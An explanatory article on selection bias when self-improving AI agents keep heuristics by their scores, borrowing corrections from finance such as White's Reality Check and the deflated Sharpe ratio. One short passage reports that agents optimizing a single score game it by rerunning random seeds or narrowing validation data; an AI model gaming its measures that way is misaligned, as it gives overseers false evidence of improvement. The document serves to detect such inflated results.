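# Selection bias when AI agents validate their own learned heuristics by outcomes

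## How agents keep what worked, and where luck enters

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Some agents improve themselves without changing the underlying model. They write down rules of thumb, reword their own instructions or save code that worked, then reuse these on later tasks. An agent usually keeps a change if the tasks went well with it. But results on a limited number of tasks depend partly on chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best-scoring ones will keep some that were only lucky, and their past scores will overstate how well they work. Statisticians call this selection bias. Investors who test trading strategies on past prices have the same problem, and finance researchers had studied it for years before anyone built such agents.

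### The loop

Agents differ in what they keep. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes several systems. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of strategies and snippets that it updates after each answer. Voyager keeps a growing library of executable skills, and TroVE keeps a toolbox of functions that it trims from time to time. Here, "heuristic" means any reusable thing that an agent learns and can keep or drop, such as a rule, a prompt instruction, a memory entry, a skill or a piece of the agent's scaffold (the code around the model that feeds it information and carries out its actions).

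A round of self-improvement begins when a proposer, usually a language model, writes one or more candidate heuristics. The system scores each candidate on a set of tasks, called the selection set because these scores decide what the agent keeps. If a candidate does well enough against the incumbent, the version now in use, the system promotes it to be the new incumbent, which some papers call a commit. Otherwise the system drops it. The next round starts from whichever version survived, and a long run may go through hundreds of rounds.

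The simplest promotion rule, greedy acceptance, promotes a candidate if it scores higher on the selection set than the current version. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on automated research for industrial search systems, describes this rule as common. SkillOpt, one of five methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), applies it to a document of advice. A model edits the document, the system scores both versions on the same validation cases, and the new version replaces the old only if its mean score is strictly higher. The standard loop in *Rehearse* (2026) applies the rule to training code. The agent runs training with a patch, then commits the patch if the metric improves and discards it if not.

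*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a well-known example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the training time. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Because this was a new test of the changes, the original improvements were probably not all luck. But the 11% measures the combined effect of the 20 changes, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

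According to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), most automated research systems use the same score to guide the search and to certify its result. Separating these uses requires a held-out set of tasks that played no part in selecting or guiding candidates. A candidate's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set. A promotion is false if the promoted candidate does not truly improve performance, regardless of its score on the selection set.

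### Three sources of false promotions

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to selecting among candidates within a round, testing repeatedly across rounds, and letting earlier scores influence later candidates.

Luck affects selection within a single round. If a proposer writes eight equally good candidates, their scores will still differ, and the luckiest one will get the top score.

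Repeated testing causes errors even when each round has a single candidate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) consider a candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference). On a fresh set of tasks, this candidate scores higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time, and greedy acceptance then promotes it. In those cases, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard errors on average, so a real loss of one standard error is logged as a gain of about half a standard error. If every round has a candidate like this, the chance of at least one such promotion in 20 rounds is 97%.

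Later candidates come to depend on earlier scores through adaptive reuse, which means scoring new candidates on the same data whose earlier results shaped them. This is normal practice, since an agent could hardly learn without feedback. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent is given a representation of all previous attempts when it writes each new solution, and each attempt's record includes the evaluator's feedback. However, the agent's candidates gradually come to fit the particular tasks in the selection set. Sun and colleagues point out that selection within a round and repeated testing would cause errors even if every round used new data, and that standard corrections handle both by counting the tests. Those corrections assume that the candidates do not depend on the data used to evaluate them, and adaptive reuse breaks this assumption.

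### A hundred useless heuristics

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and it tries 100 heuristics 20 times each. If none of them makes any difference, each one's observed success rate will have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Most of the heuristics will therefore score between 39% and 61% by chance.

The best one will score much higher. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the expected highest of N scores is the mean plus a multiple of the standard error that depends only on N. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates this multiple for N up to 200, giving 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula of about (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which comes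 to 3.24 for 1,000 draws. The best of the 100 useless heuristics should show a success rate of about 50 + 2.51 × 11.2, or 78%.

| Useless heuristics tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Best success rate, 20 tries each | Best success rate, 200 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 67% | 55% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 78% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 86% | 61% |

The normal curve only approximates a count of successes. Exact binomial figures for 20 tries are 67%, 77% and 85%.

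The number of tries per heuristic matters more than the number of heuristics. Testing ten times as many heuristics raises the best score by less than one standard error, but trying each one ten times as often cuts every standard error to about a third. For example, an agent can use 20,000 tries to test 1,000 heuristics 20 times each or 100 heuristics 200 times each. The luckiest useless heuristic scores 86% in the first case and 59% in the second.

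To judge a 78% record, an analyst has to know how many other heuristics the agent tried. That requires a trial ledger, a record of every candidate the search has scored, including the failures. The analyst can then compare the winner's score with the score that luck alone would give the best of that many candidates. This is called deflation, and the deflated Sharpe ratio applies it to trading strategies.

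Under adaptive reuse, where scores on a selection set shape later candidates tested on the same set, correcting for the number of candidates tried can understate the effect of luck. Suppose 100 candidates answer a selection set of 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The standard error is 5 points, so the best candidate should get about 63% right. The proposer sees only each candidate's total score. It builds candidate 101 by having the earlier candidates vote on every question, reversing the votes of those that scored below 50%. Candidate 101 gets about 79% of the selection set right, but will get 50% on new questions. A correction for 101 trials would attribute 63% to luck, and the other 16 points would look like skill. The example is deliberately extreme. A language model rewording an instruction probably gains far less from its past scores, though it would take experiments to find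 out how much less.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Machine learning researchers mostly call it the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

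Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves in three lines that when estimates are unbiased, the disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate averages zero or more. Disappointment here is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. It is at least as large as the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value, because no option is truly better than the best. That difference is at least as large as the best option's estimate minus its own true value, because the chosen option has the highest estimate. This last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

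The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are equally good. When they differ, the best one wins more often on merit and the curse weakens, though more slowly than the original article indicated. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the article's figures, which a simulation error had affected. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the chance is 92%. An agent refining an already good prompt is probably close to the worst case, since its candidates will barely differ in quality.

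Shared errors also weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then pick an overestimated option. If both estimates always err together, that chance falls to 50% and the curse disappears. An agent's candidates are often rewrites of one text, scored on the same tasks, so they share some of their error and the table above somewhat overstates the curse for them. Hu and Tang add that all candidates in a round are also compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happened to score badly on those tasks, every candidate's gain looks too big.

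Some real candidates are also useful. Suppose the true success rates of the 100 heuristics vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 20 tries each, the heuristic with the best record should show about 81% success, but its true rate will average about 55%. Its later results will fall back towards the group average, which is regression to the mean. An observer might conclude that the heuristic had gone stale, even though nothing about it had changed. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) likewise attributes decline after promotion to this effect.

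The size of the fall depends on how much true quality varies relative to measurement error. If s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is the standard error of measurement, then on average a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's measured lead is real. With 20 tries the share is one sixth. With 200 tries it is two thirds, and the winner scores 65% when its true quality is 60%. Testing fewer heuristics more times each also finds a better winner in this example. If the same total number of tries were spread over 1,000 heuristics at 20 each, the winner's true quality would be only about 57%.

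Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian and amounts to multiplying the winner's lead by this share. The method needs a value for s, and Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get one. Splitting the data removes the need for s. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses this approach to test whether a prompt optimizer for multilingual toxicity detection had rejected a better prompt than the one it returned. Each run had between 5 and 17 candidates, and choosing and scoring them on the same data would have overstated the winner's quality. The study instead picked the best candidate on one half of the test data and scored it on the other half, over 200 different splits. The best rejected prompt showed no advantage (−0.001 in balanced accuracy, with anything above 0.011 ruled out). Splitting leaves only half the data for choosing a candidate.

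### Two standards for error

A promotion rule needs an error rate to control, and statisticians offer two. The family-wise error rate is the chance that a series of tests produces at least one false finding, which for an agent means at least one false promotion in a run. Sun and colleagues control this rate, requiring that every promotion in a run be a true improvement with a probability that the user sets. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. If one of a run's 20 promotions is false, the run fails by the family-wise standard, but only 5% of its promotions are false. The two rates are equal when every candidate is useless, and otherwise the false discovery rate is lower.

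Suppose the coin-toss agent promotes any heuristic that succeeds in at least 15 of 20 tries. A useless heuristic, which succeeds half the time, has a 2% chance of passing. Among 100 useless heuristics, the chance of at least one false promotion is 88%. If 10 of the 100 are instead good, with a true success rate of 70%, about four of them will pass along with about two of the 90 useless ones, so roughly 30% of promotions are false. With only one good heuristic among the 100, the figure is above 80%. The same rule therefore gives very different false discovery rates depending on how often the proposer suggests good heuristics.

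Tightening the rule makes it harder to promote heuristics that work. To hold the chance of any false promotion to 5% over 100 heuristics, a simple correction allows each test one hundredth of that, or 0.05%, so the agent must require 18 successes in 20 tries. A heuristic with a true success rate of 70% reaches that threshold less than 4% of the time, so the agent would learn almost nothing. With 200 tries, the threshold is 124 successes, and the same heuristic reaches it more than 99% of the time.

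The right standard depends on what a false promotion does. A useless entry in a large skill library may only take up space, so a low false discovery rate seems good enough there. If each promotion replaces the system that all later changes build on, a harmful one stays until something displaces it. The family-wise standard then makes more sense, provided the agent can run the extra tries.

### Leaks and wrong measures

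A good record can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with luck, such as leaked information. If an agent saves a memory entry that contains the answer to a task in the selection set, the entry will succeed on that task every time, and it will look even more convincing after 200 tries than after 20. Sun and colleagues therefore require an evaluation set that is independent of everything that shaped the search from the start. Leaks are easy to overlook. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the proposer saw examples of failures from the selection set, so a larger set changed both the precision of the scores and the information available to the proposer. This was one reason they pre-registered a further study.

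The other reason is that the measure rewards the wrong thing. *Decision System Engineering* cites a known case involving reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges. As the system picks the best of more and more answers, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality it stands for peaks and then falls. Testing on fresh tasks does not help here, because the heuristic really does raise the score on them too. The toxicity study contains a mild example, in which the optimizer selected prompts by accuracy on the worst-served group. Selecting for accuracy on the worst class instead, with the same split-half method, produced a prompt that beat the optimizer's choice by 0.024, a difference that noise does not explain.

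Luck and bad measurement can overlap. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that agents optimizing a single score game it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data. Narrowing the data makes the score a less valid measure. Changing the seed gives the agent another chance at a lucky score, so a trial ledger should record every new seed as a trial.

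## Technical trading rules tested against every rule tried

A technical trading rule specifies when to buy or sell based on past prices. A typical rule is to buy when the price rises above its average over the last 50 days and sell when it falls below. In a 1992 paper, the economists William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 such rules on daily closing prices of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, from 1897 to 1986. All 26 did better than holding cash, though most economists doubted that anyone could predict the market so easily.

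The three economists warned that "the dangers of data snooping are immense". Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or test a model, so that a good result may be due to chance. The economists had tried only 26 rules and reported every one. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, argued that this might not be enough, because investors had been trying rules on the same market for a century. Textbooks and newspapers passed on the rules that happened to do well, and people forgot the rest. The 26 rules could therefore be the survivors of thousands, and a test of only those 26 would leave out most of the rules investors had tried.

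### The Reality Check, step by step

To count the whole search, Sullivan and colleagues used a test that White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, sets out in full. Its null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, is that no rule truly beats a chosen benchmark, such as holding cash. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. For every rule and every day, subtract the benchmark's return from the rule's return. The average of these differences is the rule's gain. Note the highest gain.
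2. Build an artificial history by drawing dates at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, until it is as long as the original. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. Draw runs of consecutive days (ten on average in the 1999 study), because returns on neighbouring days may be related. Use the same dates for every rule, so that rules that rose and fell together still do.
3. Work out each rule's gain in the artificial history and subtract its gain in the real one. The remainder is chance error, as it would look if the rule were exactly as good as the benchmark. Note the largest remainder among all the rules.
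4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest remainder is at least as big as the highest real gain.

Taking the largest remainder in step 3 corrects for the search, because luck can favour a different rule in each artificial history. This procedure estimates how well the best of many useless rules would do, without assuming that the rules are independent. Running the same steps on the winning rule alone gives what White calls the naive p-value, which ignores the search.

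Suppose an analyst tries 50 rules, and the best gains 8.4% a year with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A useless rule would do this well only 1.8% of the time, so the winner looks convincing by itself. But if all 50 rules are useless and unrelated, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the 50 are five unrelated groups of ten near-copies, the chance is only about 9%. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, multiplies the p-value by the number of rules and gives 90% in both cases. The Reality Check gives different results for the two cases because near-copies have nearly the same remainders in every artificial history.

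White's own example uses 3,654 models to forecast the S&P 500, each built from three of 29 price indicators. The best model correctly predicted the direction of the next day's move on 54.7% of 758 days, against 50.8% for a benchmark based on the average past return. Correcting for the search across all the models raised the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.204. If the models had been unrelated, at least one would almost certainly have done this well by chance. The corrected p-value is about what 63 unrelated models would give, so the models must have overlapped heavily. Treating an agent's rewrites of one prompt as unrelated would probably overcorrect too.

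### A century of the Dow

Sullivan and colleagues assembled 7,846 rules, including the original 26. The set contained 497 filter rules, which buy after the price has risen by a set percentage from a low, and 2,049 moving-average rules. Another 1,220 rules buy when the price passes its recent maximum, 2,040 trade when it leaves a narrow range, and 2,040 use moving averages of trading volume. They included only rules that had been in use during a substantial part of the period.

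They applied these rules to the original 90 years and then to the ten years that followed. They also applied them to S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, can be traded cheaply, and let investors bet on a fall.

| Data | Rules tried | Best rule's yearly return | Naive p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 26 | 10.11% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 7,846 | 18.65% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
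| Dow, 1987–1996 | 26 | 8.63% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 7,846 | 14.41% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 26 | 4.25% | 0.204 | 0.421 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 | 9.43% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The original finding held up, because the best rule over the first 90 years performed too well for luck to explain, even after accounting for its selection from 7,846 rules.

In the later data, by contrast, the best rule for the futures looked significant by itself, but a search through this many useless rules would produce a winner at least as good about nine times in ten. The gap between the naive and corrected p-values was wider when Sullivan and colleagues ranked rules by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The best rule for the futures then had a naive p-value below 0.002 and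 a corrected one of 0.987. The best rule by return on the Dow after 1986 made only six trades in ten years, so its 14.41% annual return was based on very little evidence.

The later decade also works as a held-out set. At the end of 1986, the best of the 7,846 rules was a five-day moving average. It had returned 18.65% a year, but over the next ten years it returned 2.8%, with a p-value of 0.322. That p-value needs no correction for selection, because the rule was chosen using only earlier data.

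Sullivan and colleagues also simulated a trader who each day follows whichever rule has earned the most so far. This resembles an agent that always uses the heuristic with the best record. The trader earned 14.9% a year over the full century but only 2.8% a year on the Dow from 1987 to 1996, and lost 5.5% a year on the futures.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest that if the five-day rule's record was not luck, the rule may have stopped working because cheaper computing and trading made the market more efficient, which removed a real pattern. They also consider whether the October 1987 stock market crash made the decade unusual, but the results held without that year's data. A third possibility is that investors had searched an even larger set of rules, but the researchers think this is unlikely to matter much.

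Some of the historical profit may never have been available. The five-day rule traded about 63 times a year, so costs above 0.27% per trade would have eliminated its gains. The simulation also assumed that investors could trade at the same closing price that produced the signal. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the best return over the century fell from 17.17% to 7.8% a year. That return was still statistically significant, but the best Sharpe ratio no longer was (corrected p-value of 0.26).

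The Reality Check cannot detect errors of this kind, because they carry over into every artificial history. Backtesting software, which simulates a strategy on past prices, can introduce other errors. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. The programs' results matched exactly without trading costs, but with them, total returns for the same strategy differed by up to 3.71 percentage points.

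### Poor rules and two later tests

The Reality Check can also reject rules that work. Step 3 treats every rule as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, even one that lost heavily and had no real chance of winning. If an analyst tries ten unrelated rules and the best beats the benchmark by 2.7 standard errors, the corrected p-value is about 3.4%, which passes the usual 5% standard. Adding 40 hopeless rules with similar standard errors would raise it to about 16%, and the same rule would fail.

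Volatile rules similarly weaken the test, because it compares raw gains. The winning rule in the earlier example, which gained 8.4%, had a p-value of 1.8% when tested alone. Adding one useless rule with a standard error of 12 points, three times the winner's, raises the p-value to about 26%.

Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, identified both problems and advised against using the Reality Check in its original form. In 2005 Hansen published a replacement, the test for superior predictive ability. It divides each rule's gain by its standard error and reduces the influence of rules that did significantly worse than the benchmark. In the examples above, this would bring the 26% down to about 3.5% and the 16% back to about 3.4%. This version suits an agent whose proposer writes many bad candidates, because under the original test, recording every failure makes it harder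 to promote the candidates that work.

Both tests judge only whether the best rule beats the benchmark. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) extends the method to identify which individual rules do. The procedure uses the bootstrap to find a threshold that the best-scoring useless rule would exceed by luck only 5% of the time, and accepts every rule above it. It then removes the accepted rules and calculates a new threshold, which is usually lower because fewer rules remain that could score well by luck. It repeats these steps until no more rules pass. With enough data, the chance of accepting even one useless rule stays at or below 5%, which is the family-wise standard.

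The extra steps help more when more of the rules are good. With 50 unrelated rules, the first threshold is 3.08 standard errors. If ten rules pass, the threshold for the other 40 falls only to 3.02, but if 40 pass, it falls to 2.57 for the last ten. The stepwise method therefore suits an agent that keeps many skills at once, especially if most of them work. An agent that replaces a single incumbent only needs to know whether its best candidate passes, and the first step is enough to determine that.

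Yin and colleagues still cite these three methods as the protections against data snooping. The *References* for arch, a statistical software package, list all three papers as sources for one of its modules.

### What an agent would have to record

To run any of these tests, an agent needs a trial ledger with every candidate's score on each task in the selection set. The bootstrap resamples tasks instead of dates, and it can draw them one at a time if they are unrelated. Average scores are not enough because they do not show which candidates succeeded on the same tasks.

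An agent that logs only the candidates it promotes repeats the problem with the 26 rules, and its p-values will be too low. An agent can avoid this more easily than a stock market historian can because, as Sullivan and colleagues point out, investors who do their own searching know exactly which rules they tried.

The test can run during the search. White shows that the analyst can fix the artificial histories at the start and store only the highest gain so far and, for each history, the largest remainder so far. Each new candidate then updates these numbers. In the Dow data for 1915–1938, the p-value of the best rule so far rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as the count reached 500 rules, then fell below 0.002 when a better rule was found. This shortcut works only while the benchmark stays the same. When a promotion changes the incumbent, the agent has to compare the old candidates with the new incumbent,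 so it should also keep their task-by-task scores.

Even a complete ledger does not correct for adaptive reuse, because the bootstrap treats the set of candidates as fixed in advance. In the earlier coin-toss example, the candidate built from votes would easily pass the Reality Check even if the ledger included all 100 of its predecessors.

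## The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting

The Reality Check requires the daily returns of every rule tried, which an investor considering a trading strategy rarely has. The seller usually shows one backtest, usually the best of many. At most, the investor may also learn how many versions the seller tried and how widely their results varied. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use those two numbers and a few facts about the best backtest's returns to correct its Sharpe ratio.

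### The false strategy theorem

Suppose that N strategies have no skill, so that their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, and that their measured ratios are independent and roughly normal. The false strategy theorem says that the best measured ratio will on average be about √V × K(N). Here √V is the standard deviation of the measured ratios across the trials, and K(N) approximates the multiple used earlier for the best of N useless heuristics:

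K(N) = (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

In this formula, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772, and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The formula comes from extreme value theory. The highest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean is its location plus γ (about 0.5772) times its scale. The location is the level that one draw in N exceeds, and the scale is the distance from there to the level that one draw in eN exceeds. For 100 trials these two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, so K(100) is 0.4228 × 2.33 + 0.5772 × 2.68, or 2.53. K(10) is 1.57 and K(1,000) is 3.26. All three are within about 0.03 of the more accurate values used earlier.

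### How long a backtest has to be

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use the theorem to work out how much history a search needs. Over y years, the measured yearly Sharpe ratio of a useless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√y. Switching from monthly to daily returns does not reduce it, because only more years help. If every trial is useless, the best ratio should therefore be about K(N)/√y. Setting this equal to some ratio S and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

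y = (K(N)/S)²

With less history than this, the best of N useless strategies will score above S on average. Seven trials are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of about 1 from two years of data, as are 45 trials from five years.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's heuristics. If a useless heuristic succeeds half the time, its success rate over n tries has a standard error of 0.5/√n. With N such heuristics, the agent must try each one (0.5 × K(N)/d)² times to keep the best one's expected lead over 50% down to d.

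| Trials, N | K(N) | Years of data that hold the best useless Sharpe ratio to 1 | Tries per heuristic that hold the best useless success rate to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 | 640 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 1,060 |

These minimum lengths limit only the expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy in the backtest. With 100 useless strategies and 6.4 years of data, the best one would still have a backtested Sharpe ratio above 1 about 43% of the time. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

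### Deflating one strategy's record

The deflated Sharpe ratio takes the spread from the trials themselves instead of assuming that it is 1/√y. The threshold is SR₀ = √V × K(N), and the formula compares the winner's lead over this threshold with the winner's own standard error:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns in its record, and Z converts the result into a probability. All the ratios must be in the same units, so if the returns are daily, the ratios must be daily too.

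The factor √(T − 1) makes the same lead more convincing when the record is longer. The other square root adjusts for the skewness and kurtosis of the returns. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and it is negative for a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally loses heavily. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make a Sharpe ratio less reliable, because a short record may contain few of the large losses.

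*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.59. Tested alone against a threshold of zero, the fund would score 0.982 if its returns were normally distributed. With its actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, it scores 0.913. A third year at the same level would raise the score to 0.953.

A blog post, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), gives an example in which the best of 100 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The variance of the yearly ratios across the 100 trials is 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.71 and the threshold is 0.71 × 2.53, or 1.79 a year. In daily terms, the strategy's ratio is 0.157 and the threshold is 0.113. The difference of 0.045, multiplied by √1,249 and divided by 1.24 to adjust for the shape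 of the returns, is 1.28. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore Z(1.28), or 0.90.

If the same strategy had been the only one tried, there would be no selection to correct for, so the threshold would be zero (K(N) is undefined at N = 1). The calculation would then give 4.50 instead of 1.28, and the deflated ratio would be above 0.9999.

| Trials, N | Threshold, yearly Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
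|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

The blog post mistakenly interprets 0.90 as a 90% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is positive. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, includes this confusion among five common errors. The figure means that a strategy with a true ratio of exactly 1.79 would score 2.5 or more about 10% of the time. The chance that the strategy is good also depends on how many good strategies the search contained.

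Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is also stricter than limiting false winners to 5% of searches. With 100 useless, independent strategies whose Sharpe ratios vary only by chance, the best one would have to reach 2.53 + 1.64, or about 4.2 standard errors, which happens about once in 700 searches. A threshold of 3.3 standard errors would be enough for the 5% limit, so a good strategy may fail this test but pass an ordinary family-wise test.

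The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios can matter as much as the number of trials. Over 1,250 days, the ratios of useless strategies should have a standard deviation of 0.45, well below the 0.71 in the example. The extra spread suggests that some trials were truly better or worse than others, or that some had shorter records, but the formula counts all of it as luck. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the threshold would be 1.14 and the strategy would pass with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.99. A few disastrous trials can therefore make a good strategy fail, much as volatile rules weaken the Reality Check. An agent whose proposer sometimes writes broken candidates would have this problem, and could use the standard error of its scores instead of the measured spread.

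The standard error may need adjusting because turbulent days in markets tend to follow other turbulent days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that accounts for this.

### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Investors have long halved every backtested Sharpe ratio to correct for data mining. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. They convert the ratio into a p-value, raise the p-value to account for the number of tests, and find the Sharpe ratio that would give this adjusted p-value in a single test.

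For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years is 3.35 standard errors above zero and has a p-value of 0.0008. If the strategy was the best of 200 independent ones, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15. A single strategy with a ratio of 0.32 would have the same p-value, so the haircut is nearly 60%.

Correcting for the number of tests lowers the Sharpe ratio much less for strong records than for weak ones. With 50 tests, the ratio of a strategy that buys shares with high earnings relative to their price falls by 50%, from 0.43 to 0.21. The ratio of a strategy that bets against volatile shares falls by only 8%, from 0.78 to 0.72. Halving every ratio therefore cuts the best strategies' ratios too much and often cuts those of mediocre strategies too little.

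The haircut also depends on which error rate the investor wants to control. Harvey and Liu give an example with six strategies whose p-values range from 0.005 to 0.06. At the 5% level, Bonferroni's correction accepts one of them. Holm's method, which controls the same family-wise error rate but is less strict, accepts two. A version of Benjamini and Hochberg's method that allows for any dependence between tests accepts four. Harvey and Liu prefer this last method for investing because an asset manager can tolerate some false discoveries.

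The haircut and the deflated ratio can lead to different conclusions. For the blog post's strategy, a simple haircut for 100 independent tests reduces the Sharpe ratio only from 2.5 to about 2.1, which is still highly significant. The strategy's deflated ratio, however, is 0.90, which falls short of 0.95. The main reason for the difference is that Harvey and Liu calculate the effect of luck from the length of the record, which gives the standard deviation of 0.45, rather than from the spread of results across the trials. Their method also ignores skewness, which they leave to future research.

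A haircut ratio measures the strength of the evidence and is not a forecast. In the first example it is 0.32, but the strategy's true ratio could easily be higher. Estimating the true ratio requires knowing how much the strategies vary in quality, as in Smith and Winkler's correction.

### Trials that overlap and trials that go missing

K(N) assumes independent trials, but most searches try many versions of the same idea. N should therefore be the effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would have the same chance of producing a high Sharpe ratio by luck.

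The number of versions tried can be far larger than the effective number of independent trials. Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month, varying the entry day, the holding period, the direction of the bet and the loss that triggers an exit. The best version had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Tested as if it were the only version tried, it looked significant at the 1% level, even though the prices were random. The expected best ratio from 8,800 independent trials is about 1.9, whereas 1.27 is roughly what 100 would give. This estimate of 100 is crude because the best result varies from one random series to the next, and any effective number between about 30 and 400 would fit.

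*Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2019) estimates the effective number of trials by clustering them so that returns are highly correlated within each cluster and weakly correlated between clusters. The algorithm then tries to regroup the poorer clusters and checks whether their average quality improves, according to CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts. The number of clusters serves as N, and V comes from the spread of the clusters' Sharpe ratios.

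The number of clusters can be too low a count of trials if the analyst picks the best single trial instead of a whole cluster. Suppose 100 useless trials form ten clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within each cluster. The best trial should score about 2.1 standard errors above zero, as if there had been about 35 independent trials, because trials in the same cluster still differ by chance. An agent would make the same mistake if it counted clusters of prompt rewrites but picked the best single rewrite.

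K(N) grows slowly, so a moderate error in N does limited damage. Doubling N from 100 to 200 in the blog post's example lowers the deflated ratio from 0.90 to 0.84. Hiding most of the trials does more harm. If the seller reports only 10 of the 100, the deflated ratio rises to 0.994 and the strategy passes easily. If the missing trials are the worst ones, the remaining Sharpe ratios will also be closer together, which lowers the threshold further.

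Bailey and colleagues compare hidden trials to an old fraud. A forecaster emails 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month the forecaster drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest the same way. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row. They can't detect the trick from those forecasts and may be ready to hand over their savings.

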